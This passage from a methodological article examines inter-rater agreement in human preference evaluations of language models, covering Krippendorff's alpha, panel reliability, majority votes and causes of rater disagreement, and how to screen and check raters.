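| Minni and colleagues | The same participants | Which of two images has the better-matching caption | 95%; mean Cohen's kappa 0.85 |

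Crowd workers have the lowest agreement values in the table, but we can't tell from this whether they are worse raters, because the tasks also differ.

Some older and better-known evaluations reported agreement as a percentage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group of contractors agreed with one another about 77% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reported that human raters on MT-Bench had 81% agreement excluding ties and 63% including them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) found that a single crowd worker matched the majority of the other workers on the same comparison 66% of the time.

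We can't rank these evaluations by their percentages, because the AlpacaFarm figure compares one person with a majority, while the others compare two people. Agreement also depends on whether ties are counted, as the two MT-Bench figures show. They still differ after correction for chance agreement, at about 0.45 with ties (where chance is a third) and 0.62 without (where chance is a half).

### How far apart the outputs are

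Agreement depends above all on how different the compared outputs are in quality. Suppose that a share p of the rater pool would choose the first response in a given comparison. Two raters from the pool match if both choose the first or both choose the second, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting the chance agreement of 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 gives (2p − 1)². If the evaluator assigns positions at random and records votes by position, then over a large number of comparisons

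alpha ≈ average of (2p − 1)²

A comparison on which the pool splits 95 to 5 contributes 0.81 to this average. An 80 to 20 split contributes 0.36, and a 60 to 40 split 0.04. The same raters, working with the same care, could therefore have an alpha of 0.8 when they compare a leading model with a weak one, and an alpha near 0 when they compare two versions of the same model. An evaluator could raise alpha just by adding easy comparisons, without any change in how much raters agree on the hard ones.

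Minni and colleagues explain the difference in agreement between their two tasks this way. Raters in an earlier project had scored the captions from 1 to 5, and the two options differed by 2.57 points on average in the two-image task and by 1.16 in the one-image task. The explanation is plausible, but each task had only ten comparisons, too few to test it well. In the two-image task, one of the eight participants cast both dissenting votes. In the one-image task, four participants dissented once each. The two options differed by 1.19 points on average in those four comparisons and by 1.15 in the six unanimous ones, so participants didn't dissent more on the closer pairs.

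Gienapp and colleagues collected a much larger set of 1,352 comparisons. In 290 of them, at least four of the seven questions produced no majority among the five workers, which was possible because most questions allowed a neutral answer. Mean alpha was −0.07 on these comparisons and 0.27 on the rest, but much of that difference is automatic because the researchers selected the 290 by how the votes had split. Stronger evidence comes from three of the researchers, who judged 30 of these comparisons themselves and had a mean alpha of 0.03. If careless workers had been the main cause of the disagreement, the three researchers should have agreed with one another. The two responses in these comparisons were evidently too similar. The researchers also chose the neutral answer more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it and so disagreed more than they needed to.

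Easy comparisons have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues included four hidden comparisons in which one proposal came from a crude keyword template. The students correctly chose the other proposal in 11 of 12 votes. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the students could tell good proposals from bad ones, and that alpha was only 0.238 because most of the real choices were harder.

The wording of the question also affects agreement. When Gienapp and colleagues asked workers which response had the more consistent writing style, alpha was 0.11. When they asked the same workers which of the same responses covered more aspects of the topic, alpha was 0.28. People can count the aspects a text covers, but few have a settled idea of what makes its style consistent.

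A published value may also describe only the raters who remained after filtering. Gienapp and colleagues removed roughly the quarter of their workers with the lowest estimated competence, and mean alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.41. They used a statistical model to estimate competence from how well each worker's votes fitted everyone else's, so removing the lowest scorers was bound to raise agreement somewhat. The 0.41 may well be a fair description of the remaining workers, but comparing it with an unfiltered value from another study would be misleading.

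### The argument from low alpha

A sceptic might argue that a low alpha means single votes are noisy, so a win rate that averages those votes is untrustworthy.

The claim about single votes is roughly right, because a low alpha means that one person's vote is a poor guide to how the next person will vote, provided the low value doesn't come from a lopsided result or a tiny sample. But "noisy" suggests random error, and alpha can't separate random error from stable differences of taste. If one rater always prefers short answers and another always prefers long ones, they will often disagree, even though each would vote the same way again tomorrow. To measure random error, an evaluator would have to show some comparisons to the same person twice.

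The step from noisy votes to an untrustworthy win rate is much weaker, because individual errors can cancel out over many comparisons. Two evaluations might each have 1,000 comparisons, with one vote per comparison. In one, the pool splits 60 to 40 for X on every comparison, so alpha by position is 0.04. In the other, everyone in the pool agrees on every comparison and X wins 60% of them, so alpha is 1. Both will give X a win rate of about 60%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, because with one vote per comparison the margin depends only on the win rate and the number of votes. If three people voted on each comparison, the margin would shrink to 1.8 points in the low-alpha evaluation but stay at three in the other, because the extra votes there would only repeat the first.

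A developer could learn about Y's strengths by reading through its wins in the high-alpha evaluation, but not in the low-alpha one, where those wins fell at random. Low agreement is also a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the individual results as training data or to check an automatic judge against them.

Careless votes can still bias a win rate. Suppose attentive raters would give model X 70% of their votes, but a quarter of all votes are random. X's win rate will then be 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% = 65%. This is a good reason not to compare win rates from evaluations with different rater pools. Within one evaluation, random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50% in the same proportion, so they shrink the gaps between models without changing the expected order.

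Wang and colleagues drew a ranking from students' votes even though alpha was only 0.238. Three students judged 90 comparisons of four models. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-5.2 won 80.5% of its comparisons by majority vote, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 77.5%, GLM-5 won 23.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 won 21.4%. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the same order from 1,200 comparisons. When the researchers redrew the human-judged comparisons at random many times, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above the other two models every time. Leaving out any one of the students didn't change the order of the four models. So it would have been wrong to dismiss the large gap between the two pairs of models because alpha was low.

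The votes give little evidence of the order within each pair, though. Wang and colleagues report that 88.3% of the redrawn rankings were within one swap of neighbouring models from the AI judge's order, but tossing a coin for the order within each pair would have given 75%. This is because the top two models always stayed above the bottom two, so only four orders were possible, and three of them are within one swap of the judge's.

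### The reliability of a panel

Another objection to the sceptic's argument is that alpha measures the reliability of individual votes, while a panel's combined result is more reliable than any one vote. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use combined ratings usually report only the agreement between individuals, which makes their data look less reliable than they are. They propose reporting k-rater reliability, or panel reliability, which is the chance-corrected agreement between the combined results of two panels of k raters each.

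Wong and Paritosh used WordSim-353 as their test case, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers use only the average of the 13 ratings, to test whether software recognizes similar words. Wong and Paritosh repeated the rating process twice with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. They then drew one rating per pair from each repetition and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets, which was 0.574. When they used the averages of all 13 ratings instead, alpha was 0.940. By Krippendorff's convention, the first value would be grounds for discarding the data and the second is excellent, although both come from the same ratings.

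One can predict such a rise without repeating anything. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910:

panel reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here K is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rating. The reasoning is that each rating has a shared part, which other raters would reproduce, and an individual part that varies at random. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by K. If r is the shared fraction of the variance in one rating, the shared fraction in the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/K), which is the same formula rearranged.

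For 13 raters and r = 0.574, the formula gives 0.946, close to the 0.940 that Wong and Paritosh found. When they estimated r from only two ratings per word pair, the predictions were still close to the measured values for every panel size up to 13. Strictly, r should be an intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical ratings, but in large samples it nearly equals interval alpha.

| Reliability of one rating | 3 raters | 5 raters | 13 raters |
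|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.275 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.571 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The last row corresponds to the document grades that Schmidt and colleagues collected. They acknowledge that the alpha for single grades is below Krippendorff's threshold. But they used the average grade of at least three annotators, and its reliability was 0.802, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The alpha for single grades would have understated the reliability of these averages.

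For raters A, B and C, the formula applies to the share of the panel that chose X on each comparison (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). With alpha at 0.275, that share has a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 raters.

What counts as good panel reliability is less clear. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual thresholds should apply to it. Arguably, they shouldn't, because any pool with an alpha above 0 will pass 0.80 if the evaluator hires enough people, so passing depends on the budget as well as the raters. Wong and Paritosh expect some readers to be uneasy about raising reliability by adding raters when clearer instructions might have achieved the same result. They recommend reporting both the single-rater and panel values, since the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data that people use.

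### Majority votes

The Spearman–Brown formula is for averages, but many evaluators take a majority vote on each comparison. In 2022, Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes. Two invented pools show that no formula using only alpha and the panel size could work.

On every comparison in the first pool, 70% of raters prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. Two raters agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so alpha by position is 0.16. The second pool is unanimous on 16% of the comparisons and evenly split on the other 84%. Two raters agree with probability 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58, so alpha is again 0.16.

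If panels of three raters decide by majority, a panel from the first pool chooses the more popular response 78% of the time, and the chance-corrected agreement between two panels is 0.32. With panels of 13, agreement rises to 0.77. In the second pool, agreement stays at 0.16 regardless of panel size, because a majority vote among evenly divided raters is always a coin toss. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.36 for panels of three and 0.71 for panels of 13 in both pools. These values are correct for the average vote but far too high for the majority vote in the second pool.

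Schmidt and colleagues faced this problem when they decided which search system the annotators preferred. Putting their kappa of 0.421 into the formula with three raters gives 0.69, but the final verdict was the majority vote of three annotators, so its reliability could be higher or lower. The 0.802 for average grades doesn't apply to the verdicts either.

An evaluator can measure the reliability of majority votes directly by recruiting a second panel for a sample of the comparisons and calculating alpha between the two panels' majority votes. If a comparison already has ten votes, the evaluator can split them at random into two panels of five at no extra cost, but this measures the reliability of a majority vote from five raters rather than ten.

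Wong and Paritosh also suggest bootstrapping, which here means drawing new panels from the votes already collected on each comparison, with repeats allowed, and treating each draw as a replication. On one of their WordSim repetitions this gave 0.943, very close to the 0.940 from actual replication. They warn that the method usually works best with 20 or more ratings per item, though their large number of word pairs made up for having only 13 ratings for each.

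With three votes per comparison, bootstrapping is misleading. A comparison that A, B and C decided unanimously will be unanimous in every redrawn panel, even though a fourth rater might well have disagreed. Redrawing can also compare a vote with itself. In the ten comparisons, two votes redrawn from the same comparison match 77.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for votes from two different raters. Panel reliability calculated from such draws would be too high for the same reason, so an evaluator with small panels needs to pay for replication on at least a sample of comparisons.

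### Errors that raters share

None of these methods can detect an error that most raters make. The Spearman–Brown formula treats whatever raters have in common, including a shared mistake, as the reliable part of their votes. Suppose that 70% of a pool would prefer the longer answer about cooked rice, which dangerously advises keeping it for two weeks. A single rater picks that answer 70% of the time, and a panel of 13 picks it by majority about 94% of the time. Two such panels would reach the same verdict in 88% of cases, almost always the wrong one. As the evaluator added raters, panel reliability would rise while the result became steadily less accurate. To detect the error, the evaluator has to compare a sample of the results with the judgment of people who know how long cooked rice is safe to eat.

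## Why raters disagree: mistakes, unclear tasks and differences of taste

In comparison 5 of the invented votes, raters A and B chose X's response and rater C chose Y's. C may have clicked the wrong button, seen no real difference and picked one, understood the prompt differently, or disliked long answers. The vote looks the same and lowers alpha by the same amount in all four cases, but the remedies differ, and some cases need none. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that much of this variation is informative, although researchers traditionally treated it as a problem to clean up. The paper proposes the name "human label variation", which doesn't assume anyone made an error.

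### Four kinds of disagreement

Mistakes include slips, inattention and misjudgments of fact, such as preferring an answer without noticing that it is false. Extra raters will outvote a mistake as long as most of them don't make it too. Better instructions help raters who misunderstood the task, but do little for those who aren't reading. A rater who slipped will usually vote differently when shown the comparison again, while one with a false belief will probably repeat the error.

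Some comparisons have no clear answer because the responses are about equally good. A rater who sees such a comparison again may well choose the other response. Collecting more votes measures the split more precisely, but the majority's choice is still close to random. Instructions can help by allowing ties. A rater can also favor different models across several pairs of responses to the same prompt, since a language model words its answer differently each time. *Compare without Despair* (2024) calls a rater's votes on a prompt inconsistent if the rater prefers each model at least once across several such pairs. One vote on such a prompt is weak evidence about which model is better.

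A third kind of disagreement comes from the task itself. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context to infer what someone meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One response described the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displayed its command prompt. Two raters who imagine different purposes for this request will disagree, and each would probably vote the same way if asked again. Adding more raters would only show which reading is more common. Better instructions help most with this kind of disagreement, because one sentence about what the user wanted could resolve it.

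Finally, raters disagree because they value different things. When this is the cause, a rater who judges the same pair twice should mostly vote the same way. Adding raters gives a better estimate of how common each preference is. An evaluator could raise agreement by instructing everyone to prefer shorter answers, but the win rate would then measure the evaluator's taste.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) has good evidence of differences in taste. Seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. Alpha averaged only 0.07 over six questions. The students didn't know which model wrote which story, yet one preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%, against an average of 55.2%. If all seven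 had the same tastes, a student's rate would seldom differ from the average by more than 13 points by chance, so these two were probably responding to different qualities in the writing. The researchers also argue that the students could agree when the difference was clear, because they were unanimous on three pairs. This is weaker evidence, since seven people tossing coins would be unanimous on about one pair in 60.

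### Asking the same rater twice

Few evaluations collect the repeat votes from the same rater needed to separate random disagreement from stable disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which was written with access to their personal information. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons again. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few repeats this gap could be due to chance.

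A rater who picks their usual favourite of two responses 80% of the time will match their own earlier vote on the same pair 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, ignoring ties. Two raters with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also match each other 68% of the time. Agreement between raters can therefore look poor even when their tastes don't differ, and an evaluator can only interpret it by comparing it with how often raters agree with themselves.

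Among raters A, B and C, 20 of the 30 pairs of votes match. Suppose all three judge the ten comparisons again a week later. If they repeat only 20 of their 30 votes, they agree with themselves no more than with each other, so there is no sign of stable differences. If they repeat all 30, all the disagreement comes from stable differences. If they repeat 25, they change 5 of 30 votes, which is half the rate at which they disagree with each other (10 of 30), so random changes account for about half the disagreement and stable differences for the rest. These estimates would be rough with only ten comparisons, but the method works for any number.

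Raters can disagree consistently for reasons other than taste. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the misunderstanding, and someone who always clicks on the left will repeat the vote unless the evaluator swaps the responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped them when it asked people to rate again how similar two responses were, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025), raters, who included professional 3D modellers, were 89.4% consistent when they judged pairs of wireframe models again. The paper attributes the inconsistency partly to slips and partly to preferences that changed during the work, which the researchers had noticed in themselves. People seem to be more consistent on questions like these than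 on which chatbot answer they would rather receive.

### What Diverging Preferences found

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual votes in two datasets to learn why raters disagree about ordinary chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. The raters chose a response or a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five raters each, who scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They also restored the comparisons with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

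The researchers called a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

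Unlike kappa, the share of comparisons on which raters diverge depends partly on panel size. If 90% of a pool prefers one response, a panel of three will contain a dissenter 27% of the time and a panel of five 41% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories. A comparison could have several causes.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
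|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How cautious to be about possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |
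| Comply or refuse | Whether to grant the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column totals about 160%, so the average comparison had about 1.6 causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater errors.

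The researchers assigned the causes themselves. They developed the categories on 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new ones from each to check their agreement. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. By Krippendorff's convention, 0.68 is high enough for tentative conclusions, but 0.62 is too low. Even with 100 comparisons, each percentage would also have a margin of error of up to ten points. Verbosity is clearly more common than refusals based on capabilities, but the order of the middle categories is uncertain.

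A bigger problem is that the "errors" category covers errors in the responses, and there is no category for careless votes. If a rater votes carelessly on two responses that differ in length, someone reading the pair will reasonably code the disagreement as verbosity. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length or format, and the researchers coded only the comparisons where people disagreed. To show that length caused the disagreement, they would need to find that these differences are more common in those comparisons than in ones where everyone agreed.

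Researchers and raters can also give different reasons for the same disagreement. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. It coded the causes of disagreement from raters' own explanations, and the results matched linguists' earlier coding with an alpha of only 0.30. So the 75% figure shows that most disagreements can plausibly be explained by taste or unclear wording, but not that either caused them. A few hundred repeat votes would test this better than more coding.

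The study's findings about AI judges don't depend on the coding. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref comparisons, with ties allowed. It picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where people's preferences diverged and 73.1% of those where human agreement was high, so it evidently didn't distinguish between the two kinds. Where one response complied with a request and the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that refuses such requests would have a lower win rate under this judge, even though people disagree about whether refusing is worse.

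### Comparisons, raters and task format

If disagreement came mainly from particular comparisons, an evaluator could find those comparisons and set them aside. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for the CoMeDi workshop on disagreement in language data. They took 720 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and collected new judgments from 33 computer science students. Two students judged each comparison, each using two formats at different times. In one format, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and rated how much better their choice was.

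Agreement was similar in the two formats. The students gave the same preference 59% of the time when they compared responses directly (weighted kappa 0.40), and 54% of the time when the researchers derived their preferences from separate scores (0.38). The researchers found no evidence that direct comparison is easier or less ambiguous. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters agreed somewhat more when they compared directly. Panels of five judged the same 612 pairs of images in both ways, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct preferences and 0.306 for preferences derived from ratings.

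More surprisingly, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the students disagreed about mostly different items in each format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, which was true of about 13% of direct comparisons and 10% of separate scores. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by 0.10 to 0.15. The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

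This conclusion is probably too strong. With two raters per item, chance strongly affects which items look ambiguous, because two people drawn from an evenly divided pool will still agree half the time. The students also never repeated a task in the same format. Their direct preferences matched the preferences implied by their own scores 60% of the time. This could mean that the formats measure different things, as the researchers suggest. But participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves only 68% of the time with no change of format, so much of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

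Other evidence suggests that some items really are harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines texts that three people and several language models had classified. It counts a text as ambiguous if two of the people disagreed, then compares each model with the third person. The models agreed with that person much less on ambiguous texts, and also disagreed more with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev, however, found almost no overlap between the items that divided their students and those that divided language models. But their models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and often judged differently from people anyway.

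Adding votes from the second format didn't settle the ambiguous comparisons either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the direct preferences with those derived from scores, alpha for these comparisons rose from −0.69 to −0.11. It started so low because they had selected comparisons on which two people strongly disagreed. Even after the rise, the four votes together gave no clear answer.

### When more than one response is acceptable

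A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who have the same opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating. They separate three things that an ordinary vote mixes together:

observed votes = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each possible set of answers. E contains the probabilities that a rater endorses a different set by mistake, and F contains the probabilities of choosing each answer from a set when the form allows only one answer.

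Suppose that 30% of a pool finds only X's response acceptable, 10% only Y's, and 60% both, and that nobody makes mistakes. If the people who accept both choose X two times in three, X gets 30% + 40% = 70% of the votes. If some trivial feature such as a neat heading leads them all to choose Y, X gets 30%. If they all choose X, it gets 90%. The pool's opinion of what is acceptable is the same in all three cases, so if the evaluator had let raters mark every acceptable response, X would have had 90% approval and Y 70% each time.

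Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect on ratings of toxic comments, using five commercial language models as judges. The usual method is to choose the judge whose answers best match a single label from forced-choice ratings. The judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one the researchers chose by allowing for indeterminacy. The task involved single texts, so the size of the effect may differ for pairwise votes, but the same mechanism applies.

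In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many responses as they liked. The researchers used a language model to generate prompts about contested topics that recur in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and working life. Three language models then answered each prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. The final data covered 107 prompts, with three participants each. Participants accepted more than one of the three responses in 70.1% of cases. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. Keeping only the winner would have discarded at least one of those responses.

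Picking one winner also exaggerated the differences between the responses. The response in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. There was no unique winner on 44 prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that forced-choice formats may therefore produce the agreement they appear to measure.

Their evidence supports this for individuals, most of whom evidently didn't think in terms of a single best answer. It is less clear whether the participants shared a hidden consensus. They accepted 65% of all responses. If three people accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would get majority support on about 80% of prompts, close to the study's 79%. The written reasons suggest that the participants weren't answering at random, but the 79% figure doesn't establish that they agreed on which alternatives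 were acceptable. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose prompts on which they expected people's backgrounds to matter.

Raters don't always give several answers when they can. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence followed from another and could select more than one label, but chose just one 83% of the time. Much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individual uncertainty. "Acceptable" is a much looser standard than "follows from", which may explain the contrast with the Malaysian study.

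### Is the majority's choice the correct one?

Evaluators who record one winner per comparison often treat the majority's choice as correct and the other votes as errors. The usual justification is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that one of two answers is correct regardless of how anyone votes, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 77% in a group of 13 and 98% in a group of 101.

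The first premise holds for factual errors, since a date or a drug dose is right or wrong whatever raters think. Whether the second holds depends on how easy the error is to spot. Most people can see that a summary names the wrong winner of a football match if they have the match report, but few can spot a wrong dose. When most raters are wrong, as in the cooked-rice example, adding more raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

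Independence is the hardest premise of Condorcet's theorem to satisfy. Raters can work alone and still make the same errors, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence each other can be misled by the same evidence or share the same misconceptions. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of comparisons, and 30% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer sounds more convincing. Each rater is then right on 62% of comparisons overall. If their errors were independent, a big enough panel would almost never be wrong. Because they share errors on the misleading comparisons, a panel of 13 would be right on about 76% of all comparisons, and no panel could exceed 80%, since larger panels are more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading ones.

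The first premise fails for matters of taste. If one reader prefers a spare poem and another a lush one, there is no fact about which reader is right, so it makes no sense to ask whether either is right more than half the time. There is also no better response to identify when the two are equally good. An ambiguous prompt does have a correct reading, the one the user intended, but a majority vote can only reflect the reading that most raters assumed.

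The theorem does apply to the question of which response most of the rater pool prefers. That question has a correct answer even when the responses are poems. A rater drawn at random is by definition more likely than not to share the pool's majority view, and random drawing makes the votes independent. A large panel will therefore almost certainly identify the more popular response, unless the pool is nearly evenly split. But the answer may differ for another pool. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that expert and crowd majorities favour different responses on some MultiPref comparisons.

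### When disagreement can count as noise

*BayesJudge* (2026) criticizes public leaderboards for treating conflicting votes as noise to average out. This treatment is defensible if the evaluator only wants an average, because differences of taste average out over many votes just as random errors do. If the evaluator draws raters and prompts at random, a vote for Y affects the estimate equally whether the rater is undecided or firmly convinced. Differences of taste are part of what the average is supposed to measure, so removing dissenting raters may bias it by removing a minority taste along with the errors.

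Averaging out differences of taste requires enough different raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against GPT-4o in one of the two settings tested. The votes came from seven students judging the same 20 pairs of stories. If the votes had been independent, the margin of error would have been about eight points, giving GPT-5 a clear lead. The researchers instead used a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and between pairs, and the 95% interval ran from 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%. More votes from the same seven students wouldn't average out their personal tastes.

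Leaving out the student who preferred the reasoning models 80% of the time would lower those models' win rate from 55.2% to about 51%, removing most of their lead. The researchers nonetheless conclude that no individual drives the results, because they found that leaving out any one student would change the overall win rate by at most 4.1 points.

An average also hides differences between raters that some decisions depend on. In one pool, every person might prefer X's response 60% of the time, while in another, 60% of people always prefer X's and the rest always prefer Y's. X's win rate is 60% in both pools, and a developer who can release only one model should choose X in both cases. A developer who can release both models would satisfy everyone in the second pool by letting people choose between them, but would gain nothing by doing so in the first. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical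 model for such group differences, which estimates how competent each rater is while allowing groups of raters to have different answers.

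## Screening raters and checking that they understood

To remove mistakes without removing minority preferences, an evaluator needs evidence about raters other than how often they disagree with the rest. This evidence comes from tests before the first vote and checks during the work. Each method misses failures that another might catch.

### Before the first vote

Crowdsourcing platforms let evaluators restrict a task to workers with a certain location, language or track record. Gienapp and colleagues admitted only workers whose first language was English, who lived in a country where it is an official language, and who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%. The approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that researchers accepted and paid for. Liu and colleagues set a lower threshold of 85%, but also required an undergraduate education and an advanced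 or native command of the language of the texts.

These filters keep out beginners and many people who couldn't read the responses, but not people who lie about themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Amazon Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Approval rates are also a weak signal, because researchers approve almost every submission. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions that showed help from ChatGPT and 99.7% of those that didn't.

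Qualification tests measure how well candidates do the task itself. Liu and colleagues had candidates judge 20 samples that an expert with a doctorate in a relevant field had already judged. Candidates passed if their scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or higher on each of four qualities: informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Of 787 candidates, 167 (21%) passed.

Such a test catches careless workers and people who can't follow the source text. It also excludes competent readers whose taste differs from the expert's, and each of the five datasets had only one expert. The resulting win rates reflect the preferences of readers who judge roughly as those experts do. That pool suits a study of how good summaries are, but not a study of what most people prefer. With only 20 samples, a candidate whose true correlation on some quality was exactly at the 0.65 cutoff would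 fail about half the time, so some of the 620 rejected candidates were probably as good as some who passed.

Raters can also be screened by their credentials. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected votes on more than 40,000 comparisons to train AI models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for tasks not in English. A degree is evidence of knowledge, but a knowledgeable rater can still be careless or misread the instructions.

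Comprehension checks deal with misread instructions. Suppose the instructions tell raters to choose the response that would be more useful to the person who wrote the prompt, and to treat a dangerous error as worse than poor writing. A check might read:

> Response 1 is short and plain, and its facts are correct. Response 2 is longer and better written, but following its advice could make someone ill. According to the instructions, which should you choose?
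>
> - Response 1
> - Response 2
> - Whichever you would rather read

The right answer is Response 1. A rater who thinks the task is about good writing will probably pick Response 2, and one who thinks it is an opinion poll will pick the last option, so a wrong answer shows what the rater misunderstood. The check doesn't test whether a rater would notice the bad advice in a real response, because the question points it out.

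Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* requires researchers to put comprehension checks at the start, let participants reread the key information, and give them at least two chances. Under Prolific's *We’ve updated our attention and comprehension check guidance*, researchers ask anyone who fails twice to withdraw but may not reject the submission, which would harm the participant's approval rate. This seems fair, since the instructions may be at fault. If a third of raters fail, the evaluator should probably rewrite the instructions.

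A rater who gets two chances at a single question can easily pass by luck. With three possible answers, someone who guesses and doesn't repeat a wrong guess will pass two times in three. If the check has three such questions and the rater must get them all right in the same attempt, someone guessing at random will pass about 7% of the time when allowed two attempts.

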